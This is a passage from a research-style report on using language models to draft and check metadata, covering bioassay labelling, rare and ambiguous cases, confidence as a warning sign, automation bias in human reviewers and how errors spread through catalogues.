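| Cell-based | Living cells from a multicellular organism | 784 | 98% | 97% | 0.97 |
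| Biochemical | Purified molecules, such as proteins | 252 | 97% | 97% | 0.97 |
| Organism-based | A living organism, which may have only one cell | 53 | 77% | 87% | 0.82 |
| Tissue-based | Tissue from an organism | 6 | Never chosen | 0% | 0 |
| Cell-free | Material from cells that are no longer intact | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The majority answer matched ChEMBL for 96% of the assays, but its F1 score, averaged across the five formats, was just 0.55. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The two rarest formats scored zero, and they count as much in the average as the two formats that scored 0.97. They contain only eight assays, so missing all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

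However, the zeros may reflect errors in the reference labels rather than in the models' answers. A more trusted source, the BioAssay Research Database (BARD), also has labels for many of the assays, and scientists from the original experiments reviewed those labels. For seven of the eight rare assays, BARD's labels matched the models' answers instead of ChEMBL's labels. A senior curator reviewed the eighth and also agreed with the models. So the models were probably right about all eight. This doesn't show that they handle rare formats well, because if ChEMBL's labels for those assays are wrong, the test may have contained no tissue-based assays.

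In a second set of 226 assays, measured accuracy depended heavily on which reference labels were used. The majority answer matched labels from other PubChem contributors 65% of the time, but it matched labels from BARD, which had usable ones for 191 of the assays, 86% of the time. The contributors had labelled only two assays cell-free, while BARD had labelled 22, and the models identified 91% of those.

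Better evidence that rare cases are harder for models comes from medicine. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the signs of disease in 2,000 patient records, in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, and asked for likely diagnoses. They tested eight small open models that a hospital could run itself. For diseases that affect at least 1 in 100,000 people, the first suggestion was right about 40% of the time. For rarer diseases, none of the eight exceeded 5%, while three much larger configurations of DeepSeek-V4 reached 16% to 22%. The drop is smaller, roughly two- to sixfold, if each disease counts equally regardless of how many patients have it.

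When a model gets a rare case wrong, its answer is often a common value. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) reports that its system often replaced disease codes that begin with an uncommon letter with codes that begin with a common one. This problem persisted even though the system's overall accuracy improved. An automatic check accepts the common code because it is valid. Models can also hardly ever recall the codes for the least used terms in ontologies.

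Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a poor safeguard if they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do. A curator therefore can't treat seven models agreeing on a label as seven independent opinions.

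Earlier experiments established that people, including radiologists and airport screeners, also miss a target more often when it is rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Students found more of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one. In a further experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the same target. Spotting a letter is much simpler than judging a record, but a curator who has just approved 200 cell-based assays could plausibly miss one that is not cell-based.

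A curator may also know less about a rare subject. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often turn to a model because they lack the knowledge to check its answer, as libraries do with books in scripts that no one on the staff can read.

### When the source lacks the information

In a second task, van Weesep and colleagues asked the models how each assay detected its result, for example by measuring fluorescence or absorbed light. The curator reviewed 11 of the assays on which the models disagreed with the existing label and judged that six could not be labelled. Most of those six entries only summarised a project and gave no protocol.

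The models had to choose one of 12 methods and had no "unknown" option, so they guessed. For an assay in a project on the muscarinic receptor CHRM1, three models chose "simple measurement", one chose "visual observation", one "fluorescence" and one "label free". Gemini's stated reason was that such projects typically use fluorescence. This is a sensible guess about the field, but it isn't evidence of what the laboratory did. All six existing labels have the same problem, because whoever assigned them must have guessed or used information outside the entry.

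Telling a model to leave a field blank when the source doesn't support a value helps only some of the time. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drug companies Bayer and Roche extracted metadata from old reports of animal studies. Bayer instructed GPT-5.4 to extract only what the text explicitly supported and otherwise return an empty value. Across 44 fields in 205 studies, the system's average precision was 96%. But for the method of anaesthesia, which the reports often omitted, precision was only 32.5%, so about two thirds of the values it supplied were wrong or unsupported.

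The same system gave an answer much less often for the country of the animals' supplier. It found only 35.5% of the countries that the curators had recorded, but 93.4% of the ones it gave were right. Some of the missing countries may not have been in the reports, which were all the system had, whereas the curators also used other company records where they could. A test that doesn't separate those cases counts a justified blank as a failure.

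A related error occurs when the source contains something close to the missing value. One report in Roche's collection mentioned "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" without naming a supplier, and the model recorded Mauritius as the supplier. A program that looks for supporting text might approve this answer because "Mauritian" appears in the source. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of research up to 2024, describes a cruder version in which models trained further on randomised trials invented trial details when they received other kinds of studies.

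Checking for these errors takes longer than checking an ordinary value. If an assistant quotes the sentence that names an anaesthetic, the curator can check whether that sentence supports the answer. To confirm that a report never names one, the curator has to search the entire report. At Bayer, an expert needed about 25 minutes per study to find all 44 values by hand.

*Beyond IID* (2026) describes this problem in selecting datasets for a benchmark of prediction models. Its curators examined 1,128 datasets from public repositories and accepted 142. They had to establish where each dataset came from and whether it represented a real task, which the repositories usually didn't document. When they asked AI agents to determine the missing metadata, the agents hallucinated and showed faulty judgement. The paper gives no error rate, so this is one team's experience and not a measurement.

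Better searching alone would not have solved the problem, because the repository usually lacked the necessary information. Users had re-uploaded many datasets under new names without crediting the source. The curators investigated by comparing a dataset's statistics with those of well-known datasets from the same field. If the origin remained unclear, they discussed whether to trust the dataset, and they could reject it. They found agents most useful for recording decisions people had already made, by filling in metadata templates from the curators' notes.

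### When several answers are defensible

One assay in the detection test screened for substances that stop cholera bacteria from swimming. The laboratory measured absorbed light to follow the bacteria's growth and fluorescence to see whether they moved. Five models chose light absorption as the method, and two chose fluorescence. The curator accepted both answers, but the form had room for only one, so people who searched for the method a repository left out would not find the assay.

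In two other assays, technicians counted by eye the holes that a virus had made in a layer of cells. All six models that returned an answer chose "visual observation". The curator was reluctant to use that term, which they reserved for the behaviour of larger organisms, and thought that "simple measurement" or "imaging" might also fit. Someone who saw only the models' matching answers would have had no sign that the question was open.

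An automatic check can't help in ambiguous cases, because every defensible answer passes it. In *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, the fields with a prescribed format had no format errors, but their content was sometimes wrong or impossible to verify. Some leaflets covered several strengths of a drug without making clear which dosage applied to which strength.

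Even experts may disagree about whether a source contains the requested information. Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, asked GPT-4o to describe the sensors in 20 research papers. One paper used air pollution figures from a monitoring centre in Shanghai, and the model recorded no sensor. One expert marked this wrong because the centre's figures came from monitoring stations. The other marked it right because the paper described a database and no particular device. After discussion, the experts accepted the model's answer and changed the reference label to match.

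The experts also changed a few labels to accept values that the model had inferred. These decisions may all have been reasonable, but each one raised the model's score, and the experts made them while looking at its answers. For a fairer test, a repository could have the experts settle their disagreements before they see any output.

### Did the models correct the expert or persuade them?

The models' majority answer differed from ChEMBL's label for 43 of the 1,097 assays. Van Weesep and colleagues sent 17 of these to the senior curator, including all ten in which BARD agreed with ChEMBL. The curator first saw the same text as the models, and later the evidence the models had cited.

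The curator immediately agreed with the models on six assays, and agreed on another six after seeing their evidence. The curator found the models' answers plausible on four more and rejected their answer on one.

The models may have corrected the curator in the six changed judgements, or the curator may have been right at first and been persuaded by a fluent explanation. Assay 2695 is an example of correction. Its title calls it a "Cell-Based Dose Screen" for substances that kill the yeast *Candida albicans*, and the curator first labelled it cell-based, as ChEMBL and BARD had. But in the BioAssay Ontology, cell-based assays use cells from multicellular organisms, and assays on single-celled organisms such as yeast are organism-based. The curator had overlooked that rule, and changed the label to organism-based.

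The other five changed judgements depended on the same rule. Three were about bacteria, one was about another yeast, and one was about the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. The shared rule supports the view that the changes were corrections, because anyone can look up the definition and reach the same answer without trusting a model. It also means that the six cases are closer to one repeated mistake than to six separate ones. If someone had shown the curator the definition at the start, the models' evidence might have added nothing.

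Assay 504631 is the one the curator rejected. It tests drugs against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the single-celled parasite that causes malaria, so under the same rule it is organism-based. Four models classified it as cell-based with high confidence. They had the right evidence, and some of them quoted passages that mentioned the parasite, but they drew the wrong conclusion. A curator who checked only whether the quotations were genuine would have approved the answer.

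Both assay titles contained "cell-based" and both votes were four to three, but the majority was right about the yeast and wrong about the parasite, possibly because the definition in the prompt gave bacteria and yeast as examples of single-celled organisms but didn't mention parasites. The models may also have been wrong about the parasite because they were instructed to rely on explicit wording, not inferred biology, if several formats seemed plausible, and the explicit wording in the title was "cell-based".

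The curator was also inconsistent about malaria assays. Two others, 488745 and 488752, also tested drugs for a delayed effect on the malaria parasite. ChEMBL called them organism-based, like 504631. The curator called them cell-based because the protocol mentioned infected red blood cells, and they are among the six assays on which the curator and the models agreed immediately. If the rule about single-celled organisms makes 504631 organism-based, it probably makes these two organism-based as well, and the curator and the models were both wrong about them. If infected human cells make an assay cell-based, the models may have been right about 504631. Either way, a repository that followed the curator's labels would file very similar experiments under different terms.

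The study can't rule out persuasion. Its only expert reviewer changed the six labels after discussing the definition with the researchers. It also had no comparison in which the expert received convincing evidence for answers known to be wrong. The closest case was assay 504631, where the expert resisted.

In pathology, an AI system led experts to give up correct answers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* compared pathologists' diagnoses of the same slides with and without the system. The errors it induced were concentrated in six unusual cases, such as an invasive cancer beneath a normal surface. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked without the system. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. In unusual cases like these, reviewers have the least to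 compare the suggestion with.

### Human labels conflict too

Of the 236 assays with formats from both ChEMBL and BARD, the two sources disagreed on 24 (10%). Half of those conflicts were between "cell-based" and "organism-based", which the models and the senior curator also had trouble distinguishing. Part of the problem appears to be that the vocabulary defines "cell-based" more narrowly than laboratories ordinarily do. When van Weesep and colleagues removed the definitions from the prompt, Gemini changed 10.8% of its answers and the other two commercial models changed 3% to 4%.

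Routine records contain mistakes as well. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's values differed from those in a cancer clinic's database in 8.6% of cases, not counting fields with empty or default values. The researchers checked the database and found that about 7.5% of its values were wrong, so some of the model's apparent errors were probably errors in the database. Similarly, *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models* found processing conditions that a model had recorded correctly but that were not recorded correctly in a published review.

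At Bayer, the existing database had average precision of 92% and recall of 82% in the 28 fields that could be compared. Many of its first-dose dates were wrong, probably because older systems had defined the start of an experiment differently. Combining the database with the model's output raised precision to 98% and recall to almost 100%. The researchers had refined their prompts on the same studies, but the results were nearly as good on 39 new ones, with 95% precision and 99% recall.

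These comparisons don't show that the model is right whenever it disagrees with an existing label. Agreement with BARD is encouraging because scientists checked BARD's labels, but those labels have been public for years, and the models may have learned some of them in training. The curator reviewed only the assays on which the models and ChEMBL disagreed, and nobody checked the 1,054 on which they agreed for shared errors.

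### Stated confidence as a warning sign

A curator who can't check everything might start with the answers that the assistant marks as uncertain. This would have worked fairly well in the assay format test. On high-confidence answers, models disagreed with ChEMBL at most 5% of the time. On medium-confidence answers, which only two models gave, the rate was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model. In the detection test, models disagreed with the existing labels on up to 10% of their high-confidence answers and on a larger share of the rest. The reference labels used to calculate all of these rates may be wrong.

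Low confidence was most useful when the source lacked the information. For the six assays that the curator could not label, every model that answered reported low confidence, with reasons such as "No protocol provided". A program could send any answer with such a reason to a curator, or replace it with "unknown".

The models' confidence was much less useful when several answers were defensible. All seven models were highly confident about the cholera assay, although they were split between two methods. They were also highly confident about the virus counts, which the curator found hard to classify. A model may find clear support for one answer in the text and not report that the text supports another equally well.

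When a request is unusual, a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, and filtering by it can even increase errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used Amazon data to test whether products that models recommended were in a shop's catalogue. Between shoppers looking for popular products and those looking for obscure ones, the share of recommended products that existed fell from 52% to 28% for a Mistral model and from 50% to 40% for Claude, but the models' average confidence hardly changed. Across 48 tests, filtering out low-confidence recommendations reduced the share of invented products by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of them it increased the share.

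A broader study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A curator who uses a model's confidence to decide which records to check could therefore spend time on easy records that are right and skip hard ones that are wrong.

Even a perfect measure of confidence can't make up for a model that is rarely right. Jiang and colleagues express this as a limit:

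share of accepted answers that are right ≤ share of all answers that are right ÷ share of answers accepted

Suppose an assistant is right about 4.6% of rare items, as the best of the small models was for the rarest diseases, and a repository accepts only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence. Even if those included every right answer, only 46% of them would be right. To get at least half right, the repository would have to accept fewer answers, use a more accurate model, or let a curator choose from several candidates for each item.

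## Do human reviewers catch the errors, and how should their review be arranged?

Human reviewers catch most of an assistant's simple slips but miss many errors that only someone who knows the rules would recognise. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong suggestions, while distrust of AI can lead them to make records worse by rejecting or changing correct ones. A review arrangement that reduces one of these mistakes may increase the other.

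### Checking a suggested value

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a short tutorial, each person checked ten AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. One screen, for example, showed a table and the AI's figure of 533 for the company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020, which are indirect emissions such as those from business travel.

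The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. Experts had already established the right answers. The experiment varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- whether participants who marked a figure as incorrect also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
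- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95

The scores cover only the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong in every condition.

Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the right figure than when they only had to click "incorrect". They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68% of the suggestions correctly when they had to enter the figure and 66% when they only had to click, but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that took account of participants' characteristics. Neither score is impressive, since someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%.

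The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. One possible reason is that some participants who looked for a replacement found that the suggested figure was correct. For a repository, accepting a wrong value may be worse than rejecting a correct one, because somebody will probably look at the field again after a rejection, while a field with an accepted error looks finished and gives people less reason to recheck it.

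Participants did not become noticeably more careful after three wrong suggestions at the start, or careless after three right ones. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Participants may already have been doing their best, or may have thought the bonus was too small or too hard to win.

About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This held when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They could not assign attitudes at random, so something else associated with scepticism may explain the result. Even so, a library that asks its keenest AI users to review the drafts may be choosing the people most likely to approve errors.

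The largest differences were between kinds of error. The last column suggests a counterpart in metadata for each.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Similar error in a record |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped number, such as one with confused digits | 82% | A wrong digit in an ORCID |
| A figure from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | The year of Halvorsen's questionnaire entered as the period her survey covers |
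| A figure that broke the task's rules about what counts | 31% | A test on yeast labelled "cell-based" |

The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so participants could have looked them up. The 31% seems to come from a single table, so it is a rough figure. On another table, the suggestion was right, but participants had to know two ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% judged it correctly.

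### How suggestions change people's own judgement

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included such groups. Their 410 participants, also from Prolific, read excerpts from recorded community conversations and chose the themes that applied from a fixed list. The task resembles subject cataloguing, because an excerpt can have several themes and reasonable people may disagree about them.

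The main test used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The suggestions appeared as plain text for one group, as text that named AI as the source for another, and already highlighted in the form for the third.

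Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form already had the labels highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift.

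The change was large enough to alter what an analyst would conclude from the labels. One label marked excerpts where people based vaccine decisions on data. People without suggestions applied it to four excerpts, making it the least common motivation in its group. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text applied it to 19, which tied it for second place. A library could see a similar effect if an assistant often suggested a particular subject term and cataloguers kept it.

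Participants took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them. Some of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who had suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

The suggestions also made the models look much better. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, though its answers were the same both times. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A library that judges an assistant by how many of its suggestions cataloguers keep would overrate it for the same reason.

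It is unclear whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, because no expert had settled which labels were right. People working alone often disagreed, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements. Schroeder and colleagues measured how strongly suggestions attract people, and Beck and colleagues measured how many wrong suggestions people accept. Neither experiment measured how much seeing a suggestion raises or lowers people's accuracy.

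### Would trained curators do better?

Trained curators would probably catch more of the errors that break a rule, which the paid participants were worst at catching. Curators know their vocabularies and have to work with the records afterwards. But neither experiment reproduced their working conditions. Curators may review for hours, and most of the values they see may be right, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants checked ten tables with many errors. Expertise also doesn't remove automation bias, as shown by the pathologists who gave up correct diagnoses after seeing an AI system's answer.

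Dobreski and Hastings propose an experiment that would come closer to answering the question. Chatbots, beginning cataloguers, and beginning cataloguers using a chatbot would all do the same cataloguing tasks. Adding a group of experienced cataloguers would show how much training helps.

The Library of Congress has asked its cataloguers what would help them review. The Library's *Toward Piloting Computational Description* reports that they hoped software could suggest subjects but doubted it could assign them accurately without expert review. They wanted to see the model's confidence and how earlier cataloguers had treated similar books. One resulting prototype showed both and let the cataloguer pick or reject each suggestion. The Library later reported in a presentation that cataloguers had reacted more positively than expected. These findings are useful for designing a tool, but they don't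 show how many errors cataloguers catch with it.

Even an expert may find an assistant's errors harder to anticipate than a colleague's. Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026), in *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, tested five older models on 87 scanned dissertations at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, most of them from the 16th and 17th centuries. In one example, GPT-4.1 described a dissertation's title page in three formats. One record gave the height as 22 cm, although the scan contained nothing to measure it by. Another changed the date from 1759 to 1770 and linked Leiden University to the Library of Congress entry for a person.

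The link was in the right format and could pass a casual inspection, and the wrong date appeared in only one of the three records. People tend to repeat their mistakes, so a reviewer can learn what to look for in a colleague's work. Arana-Catania and Jefferies found that the models' errors varied from record to record, which makes spot checks less informative. Even if the dates in ten drafts are right, the date in the eleventh still needs checking.

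### Starting from the suggestion or from the item

In *Leave the Judgment to Me*, a cataloguer describes a difficult book that arrived in May 2025, *Possessed Landscapes*, about conservation and Indigenous sovereignty in southeast Myanmar. The publisher's summary centres on the Salween Peace Park, so the park looks like the main subject. After exploring the text, the cataloguer decided that the book describes how the park came about but would be little use to someone wanting information on the park itself. The cataloguer also rejected "Self-determination, National" because nationalism conflicts with the approach to land that the book describes. The final record had nine headings, including "Indigenous peoples--Land tenure--Burma".

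The cataloguer only afterwards tried a browser extension that suggests Library of Congress Subject Headings. It suggested the Salween Peace Park first, and also proposed "Self-determination, National". All six of its headings used "Myanmar", although the authorised form is "Burma". A vocabulary check could correct the place name, but it would accept self-determination as a subject.

The cataloguer suspects that starting from this list would have cut the exploration short and made the choice of headings too superficial. This is one person's guess, and the extension worked only from the title, author, table of contents and summary. Still, the guess is consistent with the strong influence that Schroeder and colleagues measured.

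The Atla reviewer found what appears to be the same extension useful for unfamiliar subjects, and may be right too. A list of possible headings may give a cataloguer who knows little about a subject ideas they would not have had alone. But the same lack of knowledge makes it harder to see when a prominent topic is not what the work is about.

### Practices that might help

The experiments and these accounts suggest several ways to arrange a review. Most are reasonable inferences or advice, and few have direct experimental support.

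| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge the item before seeing the suggestion | Suggestions clearly change people's choices, but neither experiment tried this remedy |
| Make rejecting as easy as accepting | Tested: extra work reduced rejections but hardly changed accuracy |
| Show the supporting passage and its page number | Bayer and Roche use it, but did not compare review with and without it |
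| Send doubtful cases to a specialist | Advice, supported by the low catch rate for errors that break a rule |
| Let reviewers answer "cannot be determined" | Bayer's curators could record missing information, but nobody measured the effect on their accuracy |
| Check that a heading exists, means what the assistant claims and is narrow enough | Advice; software can do the first part |

Before opening the assistant's suggestions for Halvorsen's survey, a curator could write down "home heating", "energy costs" and perhaps "poverty", to compare with a suggestion such as "heating equipment industry". The curator might still give up a good answer after seeing a persuasive alternative. The expert who changed labels in the bioassay study had also judged the items first.

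This practice saves little time because the curator does the whole analysis. It makes sense to reserve it for fields that take judgement, such as subject and genre. *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* reported accuracy in those fields far below the project's 95% threshold for full automation.

An institution can also keep its usual workflow and use the model only to check finished decisions. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends this for literature reviews, in which researchers read titles and abstracts to decide which studies to include. The models' disagreements exposed human errors that could have made the researchers miss relevant evidence. According to the paper, its recommendations still need quantitative tests. Like any automated reviewer, the model could also raise many false alarms in a catalogue with few errors.

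Rejecting a suggested value should take no more effort than accepting it. If reviewers can accept a value with one click but must enter a replacement to reject it, they have an incentive to accept it. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should judge the suggestions and another should correct those that the first group rejects, but they did not test this. A cataloguer working alone could get part of the same effect by marking errors in one pass and correcting them in another.

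Having one person flag errors and another look for replacements later might suit the results of their experiment. When people only had to click "incorrect", they caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The person looking for a replacement might notice that the original was right and restore it.

The systems at Bayer and Roche extract values from old reports of animal studies and return each value with its source passage, page number and section name. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues say that this spares curators much of the searching. It also helps curators work out why a value is wrong. If the model relied on the wrong passage, the program may have lost part of the report, as happened when it dropped title pages that named the test facility. If the model misread the right passage, its instructions probably need rewriting.

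Quotations plausibly speed up review, but the companies did not measure review time. Their best-known figures, 25 minutes per study by hand and 1.6 minutes by machine, leave out human review. If a curator spent ten seconds on each of the 44 values, review would add a little over seven minutes per study, bringing the machine-assisted total to about nine. That would still be a large saving, though much smaller than the published figures imply.

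A quotation can be genuine and still not support the answer. Roche's system sometimes confused drugs used to anaesthetise the animals with drugs used to kill them, because some reports listed both without stating their purpose. A curator who saw the drug's name in the quoted list might approve the wrong answer. A program can catch invented quotations by checking whether they appear on the cited page, but a person has to judge whether a quotation supports the value.

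Visible evidence can also draw attention away from other problems. In *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed how 36 people with experience using data checked the answers of an AI tool that finds datasets and calculates results from them. One version of the tool displayed its code, tables and source data beside the answer. Some participants used these well, including one who discovered that the tool had matched records by beach name, even though different beaches could share a name.

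But participants more often checked whether the tool had used its data correctly than whether the data suited the question. They paid less attention to how the data was collected or whether it was complete, and a few accepted plausible results without checking them. The analysis is qualitative and gives no rates. In a metadata review, a curator with the same habit would confirm that "2021" appears in Halvorsen's methods note without asking whether that is the period her data describes.

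Reviewers caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule, so some of those cases should go to specialists who know the rules better. Specialists are scarce, and it is hard to choose which cases to send them. The model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide, and the reviewer's behaviour may not be much better. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), and those in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment became more confident when they had suggestions.

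An institution can instead choose which fields people review. Bayer's system was right about the method of anaesthesia only a third of the time, yet its merging rules always accept the extracted value for that field, because the company's older database has nothing to compare it with. Sending a field to a specialist would be safer once a test has shown that the system is this inaccurate on it.

Beck and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between reviewers as a sign of a hard case rather than as noise. This works only if the reviewers are independent. Two curators who see the same AI suggestion may agree because both followed it, so at least one should work without seeing it.

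Reviewers need a "cannot be determined" option for values that the evidence doesn't settle. Beck and colleagues' experiment offered only "correct" and "incorrect". If an assistant fills in Halvorsen's licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, a curator who has only her files can't honestly choose either. Choosing "cannot be determined" would send the question back to Halvorsen.

Bayer's curators could record that a report did not contain a piece of information, and the researchers then counted any value the model supplied for it as an error. Nobody has shown whether this option makes reviewers more accurate. If marking information as absent takes less work than looking for it, some reviewers may overuse the option, because people avoided the extra work of correcting figures. Asking reviewers for a short reason, such as "no licence in the files", might discourage that.

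Dobreski and Hastings advise cataloguers to check that a suggested heading or number exists, that its meaning matches the tool's description, and that no narrower one fits better. Software can check that it exists, as Tang and Jiang's search loop does. It can also display the official meaning for the cataloguer to compare with the assistant's description.

Dobreski and Hastings did not test the three checks, but their results for Dewey numbers give an idea of what each would catch. Of the 57 wrong numbers, the first check would have caught four and the second about 19 more. The other 34 or so were real and correctly described but wrong for the book. Looking for a narrower number would probably have caught many of these, since the most common fault was a number that was too broad.

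Some errors would pass all three checks. When Copilot classed the book on bush walking under hazardous materials, the number was real and Copilot described it correctly. Looking for a narrower number would lead only to more specific kinds of hazardous material. The cataloguer also has to ask whether the heading describes this book at all, and it is best to answer that before reading Copilot's explanation about camping fuel.

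### When does a draft save time?

Opinions differ on whether assistants save time. Chow, Kao and Li conclude in *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment* that ChatGPT could reduce the time cataloguers spend on subject headings for theses. Dobreski and Hastings cite a 2023 survey of 26 universities in which 13 reported using ChatGPT for cataloguing, but many respondents felt such tools did not make them more productive. The cataloguer in *Leave the Judgment to Me* also doubts that assistants save time, because somebody has to check each suggestion, investigate the odd ones and find the headings the tool missed.

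Whether AI drafts save time depends on how long checking takes and how many drafts need repair. In a hypothetical example, a curator needs 15 minutes to write a record from scratch and 9 minutes to check a draft. A faulty draft takes another 12 minutes to repair. If *p* is the share of drafts that need repair, the average time per record is 9 + 12*p* minutes, which is less than 15 only if fewer than half of the drafts need repair.

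| Drafts that need repair | Average time per record | Time saved per record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 30% | 12.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 50% | 15 minutes | None |
| 70% | 17.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes lost |

The break-even share of drafts needing repair is the writing time minus the checking time, divided by the repair time. Checking time has a large effect because every draft needs checking. If good quotations cut checking time from 9 minutes to 6, drafts would save time until 75% of them needed repair. If difficult material raised it to 12 minutes, the limit would fall to 25%.

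These shares refer to whole records, so an assistant that is accurate on most fields can still fail the test. If each record has 15 fields and each field independently has a 95% chance of being right, about 46% of records will have no errors (0.95^15). The other 54% will need repair, which is above the break-even share in the example. However, a single wrong field might take much less than 12 minutes to fix, so an institution should time its own repairs.

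Missed errors make an assistant look faster than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts are faulty. If the curator finds and repairs all 30, the work takes 21 hours instead of 25, a saving of 4 hours. If the curator misses 10 of them, the saving appears to be 6 hours. The extra 2 hours come from leaving 10 bad records in the catalogue, so an institution that measures only time would reward careless review.

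Setting up the assistant also takes time. In this example, staff would lose the 4 hours saved on 100 records if they spent more than 4 hours developing the prompt. A larger batch would spread the setup time over more records.

A real project of about this size shows how much the alternative matters. Aycock's *Prompting Generative AI to Catalog* describes nearly 100 volumes of conference proceedings that a library at Texas State University bought as ebooks in 2024. The vendor could not supply catalogue records, and WorldCat, the shared catalogue that libraries usually copy from, had none either. Aycock tried CatalogerGPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that produces MARC records from uploaded files.

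Over a few weeks, Aycock wrote more than 25 prompts. A bare request produced a record that lacked important fields, but when the instructions were very narrow, the tool left out anything they did not mention. Results improved when the prompt included a finished record as a model, but the tool copied a coding mistake that Aycock had made in that record. It also shortened a thirteen-digit ISBN to nine digits and often made up the titles of papers in the tables of contents.

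The free version produced only three records a day, so the whole batch would have taken about a month. Aycock, who does not catalogue routinely, drafted records for nine volumes by hand in 15 minutes, because the volumes were so alike that one record could serve as the starting point for the next. The handmade drafts and all the machine-made ones needed further work and review.

Aycock concludes that the tool was barely worth using, and only with an effective prompt. The article doesn't report how long it took to check or repair a machine-made draft, so we can't calculate a break-even rate from it. The daily limit applied to a free tool in late 2024, and a newer tool might avoid both the limit and some of the errors. But an assistant can save very little time when a cataloguer can copy and adapt a record in under two minutes. It would be more likely to save time on 100 unrelated books that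 each need a record written from scratch.

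## How do uncaught errors spread through records, and how can they be traced?

When a curator misses an error in a draft, other catalogues may copy it, researchers may rely on it, and developers may use it to build or test the next assistant. Suppose a curator approves 2021 as the time period of Halvorsen's heating survey, although the data cover 2015 to 2019. The table follows that date through five steps.

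| Step | What happens to the wrong date | Evidence that such errors spread this way |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The curator approves the record | Documented: reviewers in experiments missed many errors |
| Copied | A national data catalogue harvests the record | Documented for invented references, inferred for AI-made catalogue records |
| Indexed | Searches for data on 2017 no longer find the survey | Documented for invented references; libraries can also publish unreviewed AI drafts |
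| Used to select data | An economist studying 2015 to 2019 leaves out Duluth | Inferred |
| Reused by developers | A test treats 2021 as the right answer, or a model trains on it | Documented for wrong labels that people assigned, inferred for AI-made ones and for training |

Different studies cover different steps, and none of them follows an AI-made metadata error along the whole path.

### Invented references in scholarly databases

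The best-documented cases involve references in research papers. A reference is a short metadata record that gives another work's title, authors and date. Researchers often copy references from databases or from each other.

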